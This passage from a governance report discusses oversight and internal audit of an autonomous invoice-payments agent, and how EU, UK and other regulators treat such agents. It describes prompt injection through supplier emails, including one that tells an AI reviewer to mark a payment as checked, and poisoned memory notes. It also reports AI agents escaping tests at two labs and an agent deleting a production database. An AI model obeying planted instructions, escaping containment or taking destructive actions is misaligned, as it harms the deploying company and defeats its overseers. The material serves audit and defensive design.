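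The board must also decide who may order the payments agent to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line and nobody may punish them for it. The manufacturer could let any clerk stop the agent, because a needless stop would cause little more than a day of late invoices. Restarting it should be harder and require agreement from Koch and someone outside her department. There may be no clerk awake at 02:10 to stop the agent, which is another reason for automatic limits.

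Directors seldom need the power to shut a system down themselves, but they should know which decisions will come to them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. It says these decisions "may be" overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which leaves open which ones the directors will see.

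### New management or old?

Experts disagree about whether holding agentic AI accountable "requires new management approaches". MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group put this question to a panel of experts in 2025. *Agentic AI at Scale* reports that 69% agreed or strongly agreed, while 25% disagreed. The panel was invited, so these percentages don't measure opinion among managers in general.

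Those who agreed mostly cited agents' speed and lack of human judgment. Jai Ganesh of the technology company Harman said that traditional management systems are designed for predictable machines. Companies therefore have to define which decisions an agent may make and when it must ask for help. They can leave much of this unstated for human staff. An experienced clerk who received new bank details at two in the morning would probably be suspicious even without a rule. David Hardoon of the bank Standard Chartered argued that methods built for the pace of human work can't keep track of an agent, so companies need automated monitoring.

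Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at the airline group IAG, disagreed. He said managers already delegate to people whose decisions they can't fully predict, and remain accountable by setting boundaries and monitoring results. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai, an AI company, thought calls for new models were often a way to avoid naming one accountable person. He noted that society already governs fast and opaque systems such as nuclear power, aviation and algorithmic trading.

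Knight Capital is a useful test of Shah's argument, since its business was algorithmic trading. Its losses show that existing methods don't always work, but the firm had neglected ordinary ones, such as having a second person check an installation. This supports Dias and Shah's view of what a board should do first, since owners, spending limits and expiry dates are all old methods.

The majority has the better argument about how much a company must write down. A manager can correct a new employee after the first odd payment, but an agent may make hundreds before anyone looks, and the threat of dismissal doesn't restrain it. Existing methods seem sufficient for deciding who is accountable, but limits and monitoring need to be much more explicit for agents than for people.

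### Will the owner become a scapegoat?

Putting Koch's name in the register makes it easy to blame her for everything the agent does. Suppose she had warned the finance director in May that the agent could edit bank details, and he had kept the permission because it saved time. If the register is the only record the company keeps, she will appear responsible for the resulting loss.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record of who supplied the evidence for a decision, who challenged it beforehand, who made it, and whether anyone could still reverse it. The record would also name anyone who overrode a warning. Reviewers would then judge the decision on what people knew at the time. If they judged it by its outcome, owners might decline to be responsible for any useful agent, much as a surgeon might keep his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

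An owner's responsibility should also match her power. Donna Wilczek of Basware, which sells invoicing software, told ITPro that accountability "follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". On this view, the executive who approved an agent's role is responsible for its design, and an employee who reviews one exception is responsible only for the decision she was able to make. Koch therefore needs the authority to suspend the agent, and the board needs to accept responsibility for the limits it approved.

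These safeguards reduce the danger, but they depend on losses being investigated fairly. Directors who approved a generous limit have a reason to blame the owner, so somebody other than management should lead the review of a serious incident. Leaving an agent without an owner is hardly safer for junior staff, because the blame may well fall on whichever clerk last clicked "approve".

### Will approval become a formality?

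Wilczek also said that employees who face a long queue of proposals with little explanation will "just click through". Daria Hvizdalova of Make, an automation company, told ITPro that, as a rule of thumb, if people approve 99% of what an AI proposes, the approval is probably a rubber stamp.

A clerk can do the job perfectly and still fail Hvizdalova's test. Suppose the agent proposes 400 payments a week and two are wrong. A clerk who catches both approves 99.5%, and a clerk who reads nothing approves 100%, so both would fail. A high approval rate is a good reason to look closer, but the board also needs to know how many wrong payments got through. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge the most informative measure of control, but it has a similar limit, because a very good agent would give people few reasons to change anything.

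Asking people to approve fewer payments would help more. If a careful check takes five minutes, checking 400 payments takes over 33 hours, which is most of one clerk's week. If only payments above €10,000 need approval and there are 24 of them, checking them takes two hours. The clerk then has time to call a supplier, and the agent's limits restrict the smaller payments. After a loss, directors may be tempted to lower the threshold to €1,000, but unless they also pay for more clerks, staff could end up approving more payments and carefully checking fewer of them.

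## How can internal auditors test such a system?

If clerks approve only payments above €10,000, nobody checks most of the agent's work before it takes effect. Koch's department can review some of it afterwards, but Koch owns the agent and has an interest in its success. The board therefore needs someone outside her department to test the agent.

### The third line

Many companies divide this work according to the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. The first line is the managers who run an activity, here Koch and her staff. The second line, which includes risk management and compliance, sets rules for managers and monitors whether they follow them. The third line, internal audit, tests the work of the other two.

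Internal audit's reporting line makes it harder for managers to suppress its findings. Morrison (2026), in *Internal Audit Function*, summarises a survey of 373 heads of internal audit, mostly in the US. Most report to the board on the substance of their work, usually through its audit committee.

Internal auditors can compromise their independence by making decisions they will later test. The IIA (2024) says that auditors can use its AI Auditing Framework both to help management develop AI policies and to provide assurance over processes that use AI. At the manufacturer, an auditor who helped write the agent's payment rules shouldn't judge whether they work. Separating these roles could be difficult in an audit team of two.

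### What the professional bodies advise

The IIA's *Global Perspectives* (2021) describes an early version of its framework for auditing AI, with three components: strategy, governance and the human factor. The 2024 update says more about large language models and includes a checklist for beginners. The update aims for "reasonable assurance", which in auditing means a high level of confidence, short of certainty. The IIA's summary of the update doesn't mention agents.

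In its June webinar, *Agentic AI* (2026), the IIA told auditors that it was not too early to think about agents, even if agents were not in their audit plan for the year. By August, the IIA had also added questionnaires for boards, audit committees and managers, according to IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026).

None of this is binding in the way the IIA's Topical Requirements are. IIA Belgium's *Topical Requirements for internal auditing* explains that auditors must apply these when a risk assessment identifies the topic, and must document a reason for leaving out any part. There seems to be no requirement on AI, but the first one covers cybersecurity. It would presumably apply to an agent's passwords and access rights, but not to whether the agent should have relied on information from a supplier.

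*The Growing Challenge of Auditing Agentic AI*, from ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, warns that agents' decisions often cannot be clearly traced. ISACA added guidance on AI to the fifth edition of its IT audit framework, published in February 2026, and offers a credential in AI auditing. Its *Audit and Assurance Guidance for the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* recommends a library of AI controls that auditors can test, but acknowledges that there was no single standard method for auditing AI at the time.

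IIA Spain's *Internal Audit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Business Processes* contains a sample work programme covering strategy, governance, data architecture, data quality, performance, the "black box" problem and human bias. An auditor who completed it would know a lot about how the manufacturer manages AI, but might still not know whether the agent had a good reason for a payment at 02:10. Ambient systems need further tests, which an auditor can put together from ordinary audit methods. The seven tests below are a proposal, and nobody appears to have tried the whole set on a working system.

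### Finding unregistered agents

The audit starts with a search for agents, because auditors can test only the systems they know about. *AI Is Here*, from the accounting firm Weaver, recommends asking department heads where automation affects decisions and listing purchased tools that may contain AI. This approach is sensible, but it will miss an agent whose owner has left or forgotten about it.

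Even a forgotten agent needs credentials to reach other software and something to trigger it. The auditor can therefore ask the IT department for a list of all service accounts, access keys, scheduled jobs, and programs that automatically receive new emails or database changes. Suppose 31 of the manufacturer's service accounts have called a language model in the past 90 days. Nine belong to agents in the register and 14 to chatbots and search tools that work only when someone asks, so the auditor still needs an explanation for the other eight.

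The list of scheduled jobs matters because an agent that runs once a year may have made no calls in those 90 days. Bills from model providers can also help the auditor find agents. This search can still miss agents that run under an employee's own login or inside software the company rents. The auditor has to ask suppliers about agents in rented software. Wolters Kluwer's *AI governance auditing explained* (2026) says companies should give such systems the same attention as their own.

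Auditors should start with unregistered agents that can pay money or delete data. Pironti's *Five Key Considerations for Securing Agentic AI* (2026) cites an April 2026 incident in which an agent deleted PocketOS's entire production database. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies in the US and allied countries issued guidance on agents. According to Kiteworks' *Agentic AI Now Requires Privileged Identity Controls* (2026), the guidance calls for governing agents much like high-risk service accounts.

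### From a payment back to its trigger

Next, the auditor picks a payment from the bank statement, because choosing from the agent's log would miss any payment not recorded there. She works backwards from the payment to find the tool call, the text the model received before making it, the trigger, the standing instruction in force at the time, any approval, and the owner.

The auditor should record where the audit trail breaks and how long the trace took. If tracing one payment takes two weeks, the company has little hope of tracing 20 after a fraud. ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 IT audit, security and privacy professionals, and 43% had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. Asking staff to trace a real payment tests this ability better than asking how confident they are.

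The auditor should choose the payments herself and give Koch's department no warning. At least one should be a scheduled payment to an account whose details changed recently, since the cause of the payment may lie in an earlier run. If the audit trail shows only that the schedule started the payment, the company can't explain payments of that kind.

### A planted email

In the third test, the auditor sends the agent a fraudulent email. She writes to the supplier mailbox at night, posing as a supplier with new bank details. Under the register entry, the agent should change nothing and a clerk should deal with the request in the morning. She records this expected result before sending the email. She uses an invented supplier and a bank account that the company owns, so that a payment would do no damage.

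This tests the agent, the accounting system and the clerk together, and the auditor needs to report on each. If the agent tries to change the details and the accounting system blocks it, the company has lost nothing, but the agent has still failed. The clerk may fail too, for example by calling the phone number in the fraudulent email.

The auditor should send more than one test email, because an agent may respond differently each time. ERMProtect, a consultancy, lists this variability as the first of seven reasons why agents are hard to audit, because auditors are used to running a test once and recording the result. The auditor should also vary the wording and timing of the emails, and in some tests put a misleading note in the agent's memory.

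The auditor must also clean up after the test. The agent may save notes about the invented supplier, and a later merge could mix them with notes about real suppliers. She should keep a copy of these notes as evidence and then remove the originals from the memory the agent searches.

### When nothing happened

To find missed actions, the auditor needs a list of events that should have led the AI system to act. Such a list is easy to get for invoices. If the accounting system shows 1,200 invoices due last month and the bank shows payments for 1,191, she has nine missing payments to explain.

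Emails are harder to check because nobody has a list of the right responses. She could draw 100 emails at random from those that led to no tool call and ask an experienced clerk what he would have done with each one. She shouldn't tell him that the agent ignored them all, because he might then look for reasons to agree with it. A supplier's warning about a hacked mailbox would probably stand out. Less obvious cases may need a second clerk, and if the two disagree, the agent's instructions may also be unclear.

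### The source of a memory note

For the fifth test, the auditor searches the agent's memory for notes that could justify an action. She can start by searching for words such as "confirmed", "approved" and "always". She then traces each note to its source and checks whether the source exists, whether the note matches it, and whether the source's author had the authority to make the statement. The phone note would fail because the original email contained only a stranger's claim.

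If the company doesn't record how its agent rewrites notes, the auditor can compare a note with the emails that arrived shortly before the agent saved it. If she can't trace the note to a source, she should report it as unsupported, even if it later turns out to be true. She should also trace some notes chosen at random, because a note such as "new account in use since May" contains none of her search terms and could do as much harm as the notes her search finds. For any note that fails, she also needs to find the payments that relied on it.

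### The stop and the owner

Few organisations seem to practise stopping their AI systems. In the same poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% didn't know whether a documented process for shutting one down existed, and only 12% said their organisation had such a process and tested it regularly. Some respondents may not have been the right people to ask, so organisations could be better prepared than these figures suggest.

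The auditor should order the stop on a night when payments are waiting and time how long it takes for the last one to leave the bank. She should then wait for the next scheduled run to see whether it starts the agent again. She should also watch what the agent does after the restart. If 300 emails arrived during the stop and clerks dealt with some of them by hand, the agent could work through the backlog and pay the same invoices twice.

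In the last test, the auditor compares the register with the personnel department's list of people who have left or changed jobs. For every expired entry, she tries the agent's credentials to make sure they no longer work. She can also ask each remaining owner what their agent is allowed to do and when they last read its instructions. One in five respondents to ISACA's poll didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm, and listing an owner in the register doesn't help much if the owner doesn't know either.

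### How many actions to check

Tracing a few payments can show that something is wrong, but not how often. For that, the auditor needs a random sample. Suppose a share p of all the agent's actions is wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen action is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. She wants a sample large enough that, if the error rate were p, she would have at most a 5% chance of finding no errors:

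(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

If an auditor checks 299 actions and all are correct, she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, she needs to check 2,995 actions with no errors. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives the approximate number of actions needed.

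A rate of 1% would be far too high for the payments agent. Suppose it takes 40,000 actions a month, counting every email, database query and memory note as well as the payments. Even an error rate of 0.1% would mean 40 wrong actions a month. An auditor who checked a sample of 299 actions each month would miss all 40 in about 74% of months (0.999²⁹⁹).

At five minutes each, 299 checks take about 25 hours and 2,995 take about 250, which is more than six weeks of full-time work. These sample sizes are enough only if the auditor finds no errors and recognises every error she sees. To show that the error rate is below 1%, she needs a sample of 473 if she finds one error, or 373 if she finds none but would notice only 80% of the errors in the sample.

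Random samples also often miss rare actions. Suppose 60 of the month's actions are payments to accounts the company has never used before. A random sample of 299 would contain none of them about 64% of the time. It would be better to check all 60, which takes five hours, and sample the other actions.

The same formula applies to planted emails. If the agent would fall for a particular trick one time in ten, a single test would miss the weakness 90% of the time. The auditor would need 29 independent tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the agent fail at least once.

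The result applies only to logged actions from the period she sampled. If the company switches to a new model in July, a clean sample from June provides little assurance about August.

### Checking every record

A program can check all 40,000 actions against written rules overnight. It can find payments over the limit, unapproved payments, duplicate payments, and differences between the agent's log and the bank statement. For rules like these, checking everything is better than sampling.

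Automated checks catch only errors that someone has written a rule for and that leave a trace in the records. A payment based on the phone note could pass every check if the amount was within the limit and the account was more than a day old. Anthropic's search of 141,000 transcripts had a similar limit. Auditors still need to sample at random, because a person reading closely can find a kind of error nobody expected.

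False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a check catches 36 of the 40 wrong actions and wrongly flags 2% of the correct ones. It would produce about 835 alerts, of which only 4% would be real errors. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 70 hours. Staff who see so many false alarms may stop reading the alerts.

The auditor has to test the check on the agent as well as the agent itself. She can insert known errors into a copy of the records, run the check on that copy, and see whether it raises an alert and whether anyone responds. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Need Security Training* (2025) reports that a speaker, Maneval, compared much AI monitoring to a shop that counts its cartons of milk but never checks whether the milk is spoiled. Counting an agent's payments without checking any supplier's details would be a similar mistake.

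Some audit departments aren't equipped for this work yet. In KPMG's *2026 Nordic Internal Audit Survey* (2026), 55% of respondents kept records of risks and controls in spreadsheets because they had no dedicated system. The survey covered only 47 audit leaders, so its percentages are rough.

### AI as the auditor

AI models can read text that fixed rules can't handle, such as the emails behind 40,000 actions, and auditors are starting to use them. In a late-2025 survey of North American audit leaders, 19% reported using AI extensively in fieldwork and another 39% occasionally, according to Optro, which sells audit software. In the IIA podcast *Preparing Audit Teams for Swarm Auditing*, two guests from PayPal describe combining human judgment with many AI agents that work in parallel.

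The main objection is that the auditing model may make the same mistakes as the agent, and there is good evidence that models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared many models' answers on standard tests. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure won't carry over directly to payments, because it comes from test questions and models that are now old.

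Using a second model to audit an agent can be much less useful than it looks if both models tend to make the same errors. Suppose the agent takes 40 wrong actions and the auditing model misses 10% of errors. If its misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, four wrong actions get through. If the two models share a blind spot that covers half of the 40, the auditing model misses those 20 and two of the other 20, so 22 get through. A test on planted errors might never reveal this, because the person who chose them didn't know about the blind spot.

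Using an auditing model from another company may help, but giving it different evidence would probably help more. Any model that reads "confirmed by phone" in the agent's memory, with nothing to compare it with, could accept the payment. If the auditing model also has the original email and the company's phone records, it could detect that no call took place. Auditors should keep the agent's own explanation of a payment out of the first review, since it could mislead the auditing model as easily as it did the agent.

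Because the log contains emails, a stranger who writes to the mailbox agent can also give the auditing model instructions, for instance by adding a line that tells any reviewer to mark the payment as checked. The auditing model should therefore not be able to change records or close a case. A person should read the actions it flagged and a random sample of those it cleared.

AI agents made errors in the OpenAI investigation, and AI judges gave lenient ratings in the study by Oh and colleagues. These findings support using a model to choose which payments an auditor looks at first, but not as the only basis for telling the board that the rest are fine.

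### Are auditors ready?

Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2026/27* surveyed 797 senior internal auditors in Europe about 16 kinds of risk. Digital disruption, which includes AI, ranked second for importance, up from third in the previous edition, *Risk in Focus 2026*. It ranked last for how well organisations manage it and twelfth for how adequately internal audit covers it. It also ranked first for planned increases in coverage, so the gap between its importance and its coverage may narrow.

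Other surveys with weaker samples found similar results. Among the 47 Nordic audit leaders KPMG surveyed, 87% used AI in their own work, but only 38% audited AI or machine learning and 17% felt well prepared to audit new technologies. *Focus on the Future 2026* (Chambers, 2026) reports that 28% of 213 audit leaders were confident their teams could audit AI risks effectively. Optro commissioned that survey and drew respondents from its own customer panel. None of these figures measures whether auditors can find a fault in an agent, and some of the confident leaders may be wrong about their teams' abilities.

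The Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal Audit Is Being Asked to Do More with Less* (2026) reports that the share of North American audit departments with budget cuts rose from 11% to 19% between 2024 and 2025. A team without the budget for 250 hours of sampling could trace three payments, plant some emails and try the stop control. These would be the best first tests for most companies because they take only days and directors can easily understand a failure.

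### Can a company audit itself?

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, published in 2020 by Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposes a five-stage internal audit for AI systems. Auditors define what the system is for and whom it might harm, map the people and parts involved, collect documents from the developers, test the system, and then decide with the developers how to reduce the risks. The audit takes place before launch, while the company can still change or abandon the product. An ambient system also needs audits after launch, because its memory keeps changing.

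*Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (Schuett, 2024) argued that internal audit at companies building the most advanced models could identify weak risk management, give the board a more accurate picture, and offer employees somewhere to report concerns. At OpenAI, an audit of how warnings reach leaders might have shown in advance why a report like the one in May could fail to get to those who needed it, though internal audit works too slowly to have stopped the attack itself. Schuett also acknowledged that senior managers can capture an internal audit department.

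Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that internal auditing is insufficient and "easily becomes safety-washing", giving a false impression of safety. They point out that nobody would accept a business that refused an outside audit of its accounts because it had checked them itself, or one that wrote its own accounting standards. They want independent boards to set and keep updating standards for AI audits, with input from developers, regulators and the people AI systems affect.

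One reply is that internal audits are for directors, not the public, and directors need to know whether controls work even if the public doesn't believe the report. Internal auditors also have access that outsiders may lack, and can examine a system before anything goes wrong. Manheim and colleagues accept that internal audits have advantages, and for similar reasons they want outside evaluators to work inside companies.

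Another reply is that outside auditors can fail too, as Enron's did. A company usually chooses and pays its auditor, and Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that auditors find it hard to resist restrictive confidentiality terms. They support their proposal mainly by comparison with aviation, nuclear power, medicines and accounting, but these comparisons don't show how well a standards board would cope with a technology that changes every few months.

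These replies justify having internal audit, but not relying on it alone when other people bear the risk. If the manufacturer's agent loses the company's own money, a frank report to the board may be enough. If an AI developer tells the public that its agents are safe, the public has no reason to trust an unpublished report by the developer's employees.

Manheim and colleagues also say that an audit must be able to fail, and internal auditors can adopt this rule without waiting for a standards board. The report should include faults even if the company fixes them during the audit. They consider it a warning sign if a company's own monitoring has caught no failures before the auditors arrive. At an error rate of 0.1%, the payments agent would take 480 wrong actions a year, so if Koch's incident list is empty, the auditor should ask who has been checking for errors.

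## What can regulators demand?

A regulator can force a company to keep records and hand them over, but only if a law covers the company and what its system does. Such records give outsiders better evidence than an unpublished internal audit. Most AI-specific law would not cover the manufacturer's payments agent.

### Would the EU AI Act cover the payments agent?

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some are parts of products already covered by EU safety law. Others have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which Cuatrecasas summarises as covering fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for those in products.

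Paying invoices is on neither list. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, regardless of how much money it controls or how often it acts without a prompt. The payments agent can pay out €100,000 a day, yet the Act would not require the manufacturer to log its actions, report the €48,000 loss or show anyone its records. By contrast, software that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk even if a person made every final decision.

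The payments agent could become high-risk if managers started using its notes about which clerks answer suppliers slowly to assess those clerks. Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to evaluate workers' performance. Under the Act, a company that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose counts as its provider and takes on a provider's heavier duties.

It is less clear what happens if the agent starts passing such notes to a staff appraisal system by itself. According to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A use that nobody specified might therefore not count as part of the intended purpose, even if it affected people's careers. An auditor can at least compare the purpose in the agent register with what the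 agent has been doing.

### Logs for high-risk systems

Suppose the manufacturer also has an agent that reads job applications as they arrive by email and rejects unsuitable ones. This agent is also ambient, and it would be high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that they can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act doesn't specify which data other high-risk systems must record. The provider has to work that out from the system's purpose and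 a risk assessment.

A log of inputs, outputs and times might satisfy the EU AI Act and still omit the version of the standing instruction or the source of a memory note. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that where people and AI share the work, even a log with tool calls and model versions falls short of the Act, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. That is a plausible reading of "traceability", but no regulator can enforce it for Annex III systems before December 2027.

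Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Six months is short for a system with a memory. If the recruitment agent noted in January that an applicant was "not suited to shift work" and used the note when she applied again in October, the log showing where the note came from could be gone by then. The Act also requires logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a regulator could argue that the company should have kept the log for as long as the note. Banks and insurers must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

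Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and to monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that most of these obligations are duties to take care, while the duty to suspend is absolute. A company can't be sure of meeting that duty unless it has tried to stop its agent.

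Many systems will be exempt from these duties for years. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an Annex III system already on the market before 2 December 2027 must comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption suits conventional software, which stays the same until someone changes it. An ambient system saves new notes every day, so its behaviour could change greatly without any change to its design. Replacing its model might count as a substantial modification, but the gradual growth of its memory probably wouldn't.

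### Reporting incidents and opening the files

The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* lists what counts, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Death and serious harm to health also count. The provider has 15 days to report after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, but only two days in cases such as the disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page.

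The 15-day reporting period starts only when someone notices the problem. If the recruitment agent rejected every applicant over 50, each of them would see an ordinary rejection, and the period might never start. Someone at the company would have to compare the rejections to see the pattern, which is a good reason to audit decisions that nobody has complained about.

Once it has reported an incident, the provider must investigate. Under draft European Commission guidance, as described by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the provider may not make changes to the system during the investigation that could affect later analysis without telling the authorities. An ambient system could alter the evidence by itself, since the next nightly merge may rewrite the note that caused the problem. The provider should therefore stop the agent and copy its memory before doing anything else.

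Under Article 21 of the Act, an authority that makes a reasoned request is entitled to documents showing that the system complies and to the logs under the provider's control. Article 74 also gives authorities full access to the provider's documentation and the system's training and testing data, where they need it for their work. They can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have failed or proved insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. If a bank uses the system to provide financial services, the authority is normally the bank's financial supervisor.

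Article 74 doesn't mention an agent's memory, though the memory may explain a rejection better than the source code. The authorities' general power to demand relevant data probably covers it, if the company still has it. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

### The Commission and the model makers

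The companies that make general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, have separate duties under the Act. The European Commission enforces these itself, through its AI Office, and has been able to fine the companies since August 2026.

The July amendment also gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems whose model and software come from the same company or group. It can demand information, carry out inspections, make a company's promises binding and impose fines, Cuatrecasas reports. OpenAI's Dots would presumably come under the AI Office, because OpenAI makes both the agent and the model. If the manufacturer built its recruitment agent on a rented model, a national authority would supervise the agent, so two similar ambient systems could have different regulators.

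The first test of the Commission's powers will probably concern the agents that broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing their replies to requests for information. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. The Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, which affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic had since changed their risk assessments.

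Regulators face a legal difficulty because the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules to a test, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped from one and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risks of developing them, so the Commission could argue that an escape shows a company assessed those risks badly.

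The second argument looks stronger because it concerns what the company did before the escape. Under the first, a company's duties would depend on whether its agent happened to escape. With either argument, the Commission will rely heavily on companies' own counts of incidents. Anthropic found its cases only because it searched its old transcripts, and a company that hadn't searched could truthfully report that it knew of none.

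### Britain's financial regulator

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers and investment firms, says in *AI and the FCA* that it does not plan extra regulations for AI and will rely on existing ones. It argues that this is the best way to support growth. The existing rules mostly specify results, such as avoiding foreseeable harm to customers, and let firms decide how to achieve them.

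The board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked one of its executives, Sheldon Mills, to examine whether the existing framework would still work in 2030. His *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (FCA, 2026) appeared on 6 July 2026. The law firm Freshfields (2026) reports that the review found the framework a strong foundation but expected several parts, including the rules on senior managers, to come under pressure as AI starts to act for firms and customers. The review recommended a "disciplined and progressive" adaptation.

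Reed and colleagues quote a sharper passage in which Mills warns of a gap between the outcomes of AI decisions and the regulator's ability to identify who was responsible for them. Mills also told the Financial Times that the FCA would need greater authority, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that by October the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, was telling a parliamentary committee that the FCA wasn't asking for new powers yet. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Mills was partly concerned with chatbots from companies that the FCA doesn't regulate, and Rathi accepted that Parliament might eventually have to change what the FCA regulates.

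In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice from firms it had worked with. The examples contain 20 short case studies and create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The poor practice included gaps in documentation and auditability at firms without a formal process for testing and approving AI, according to National Law Review (2026). Other firms accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them, and one firm had to redesign a product after the model it depended on was retired.

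The FCA also said in October that firms' incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). This could produce better evidence than the EU's duty to report serious incidents. If another control blocked a bank's agent from changing a customer's account details, nobody would be harmed, but the attempt would still reveal a fault. Much depends on how the FCA defines "significant", because a busy agent might have harmless attempts blocked every day.

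A page on agentic AI followed on 24 November. The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and what controls they need "in real time and in stress situations", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. This applies even if another company supplies the agent. Banks also have to prepare for customers who use their own agents. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that banks should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions.

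### When a manager is personally liable

The FCA can punish individuals as well as firms. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager at a regulated firm has written responsibility for part of the business. To hold a manager liable for a breach by the firm, the FCA has to prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible at the time for the part of the business where it happened, and that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The penalties include fines and bans from working in finance.

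If a bank had used the payments agent, the FCA would probably start with the executive in charge of payments. She couldn't defend herself by saying that nobody had asked the agent to pay. She would need evidence that she had taken reasonable steps, such as a reviewed entry in the agent register, a tested way to stop the agent, and reports showing that staff had followed up warnings.

The rule works less well when a manager couldn't have foreseen the fault. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation assumes people can both understand a risk and control it, but an agent's user may lack information that only the model's maker has. The manager could take every reasonable step and still miss a weakness in the model. The FCA could then act against the bank, but no individual would be liable.

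Few firms seem to have tested this so far. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but only 2% had given them broad autonomy, Legal 500 reports. For their most important AI systems from outside suppliers, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts, which are a weak basis for claiming to understand a system.

It is also unsettled who bears the loss when an agent pays the wrong person. In May, Freshfields (2026) suggested that regulators might copy Britain's scheme for people who are tricked into making a payment. The bank that sent the money usually has to reimburse the customer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The scheme protects consumers, so it wouldn't help a company like the manufacturer. Payment Expert (2026) reported in March that the FCA would consider whether payments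 by agents need different rules.

Outside finance, the position is similar but vaguer. Four UK regulators, including the FCA and the data protection regulator, said jointly in October that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. However, their statement does not give them a log to inspect.

### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, before most other countries had written guidance specifically for agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before launch, decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do. The manufacturer would find the framework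 more useful than the AI Act because it applies to agents in any line of business.

The US federal government has also produced mostly voluntary guidance. In February 2026, the standards agency NIST began a standards initiative for AI agents that covers their security and identity. Standards like these matter mainly when a contract, court or regulator adopts them as the measure of reasonable care.

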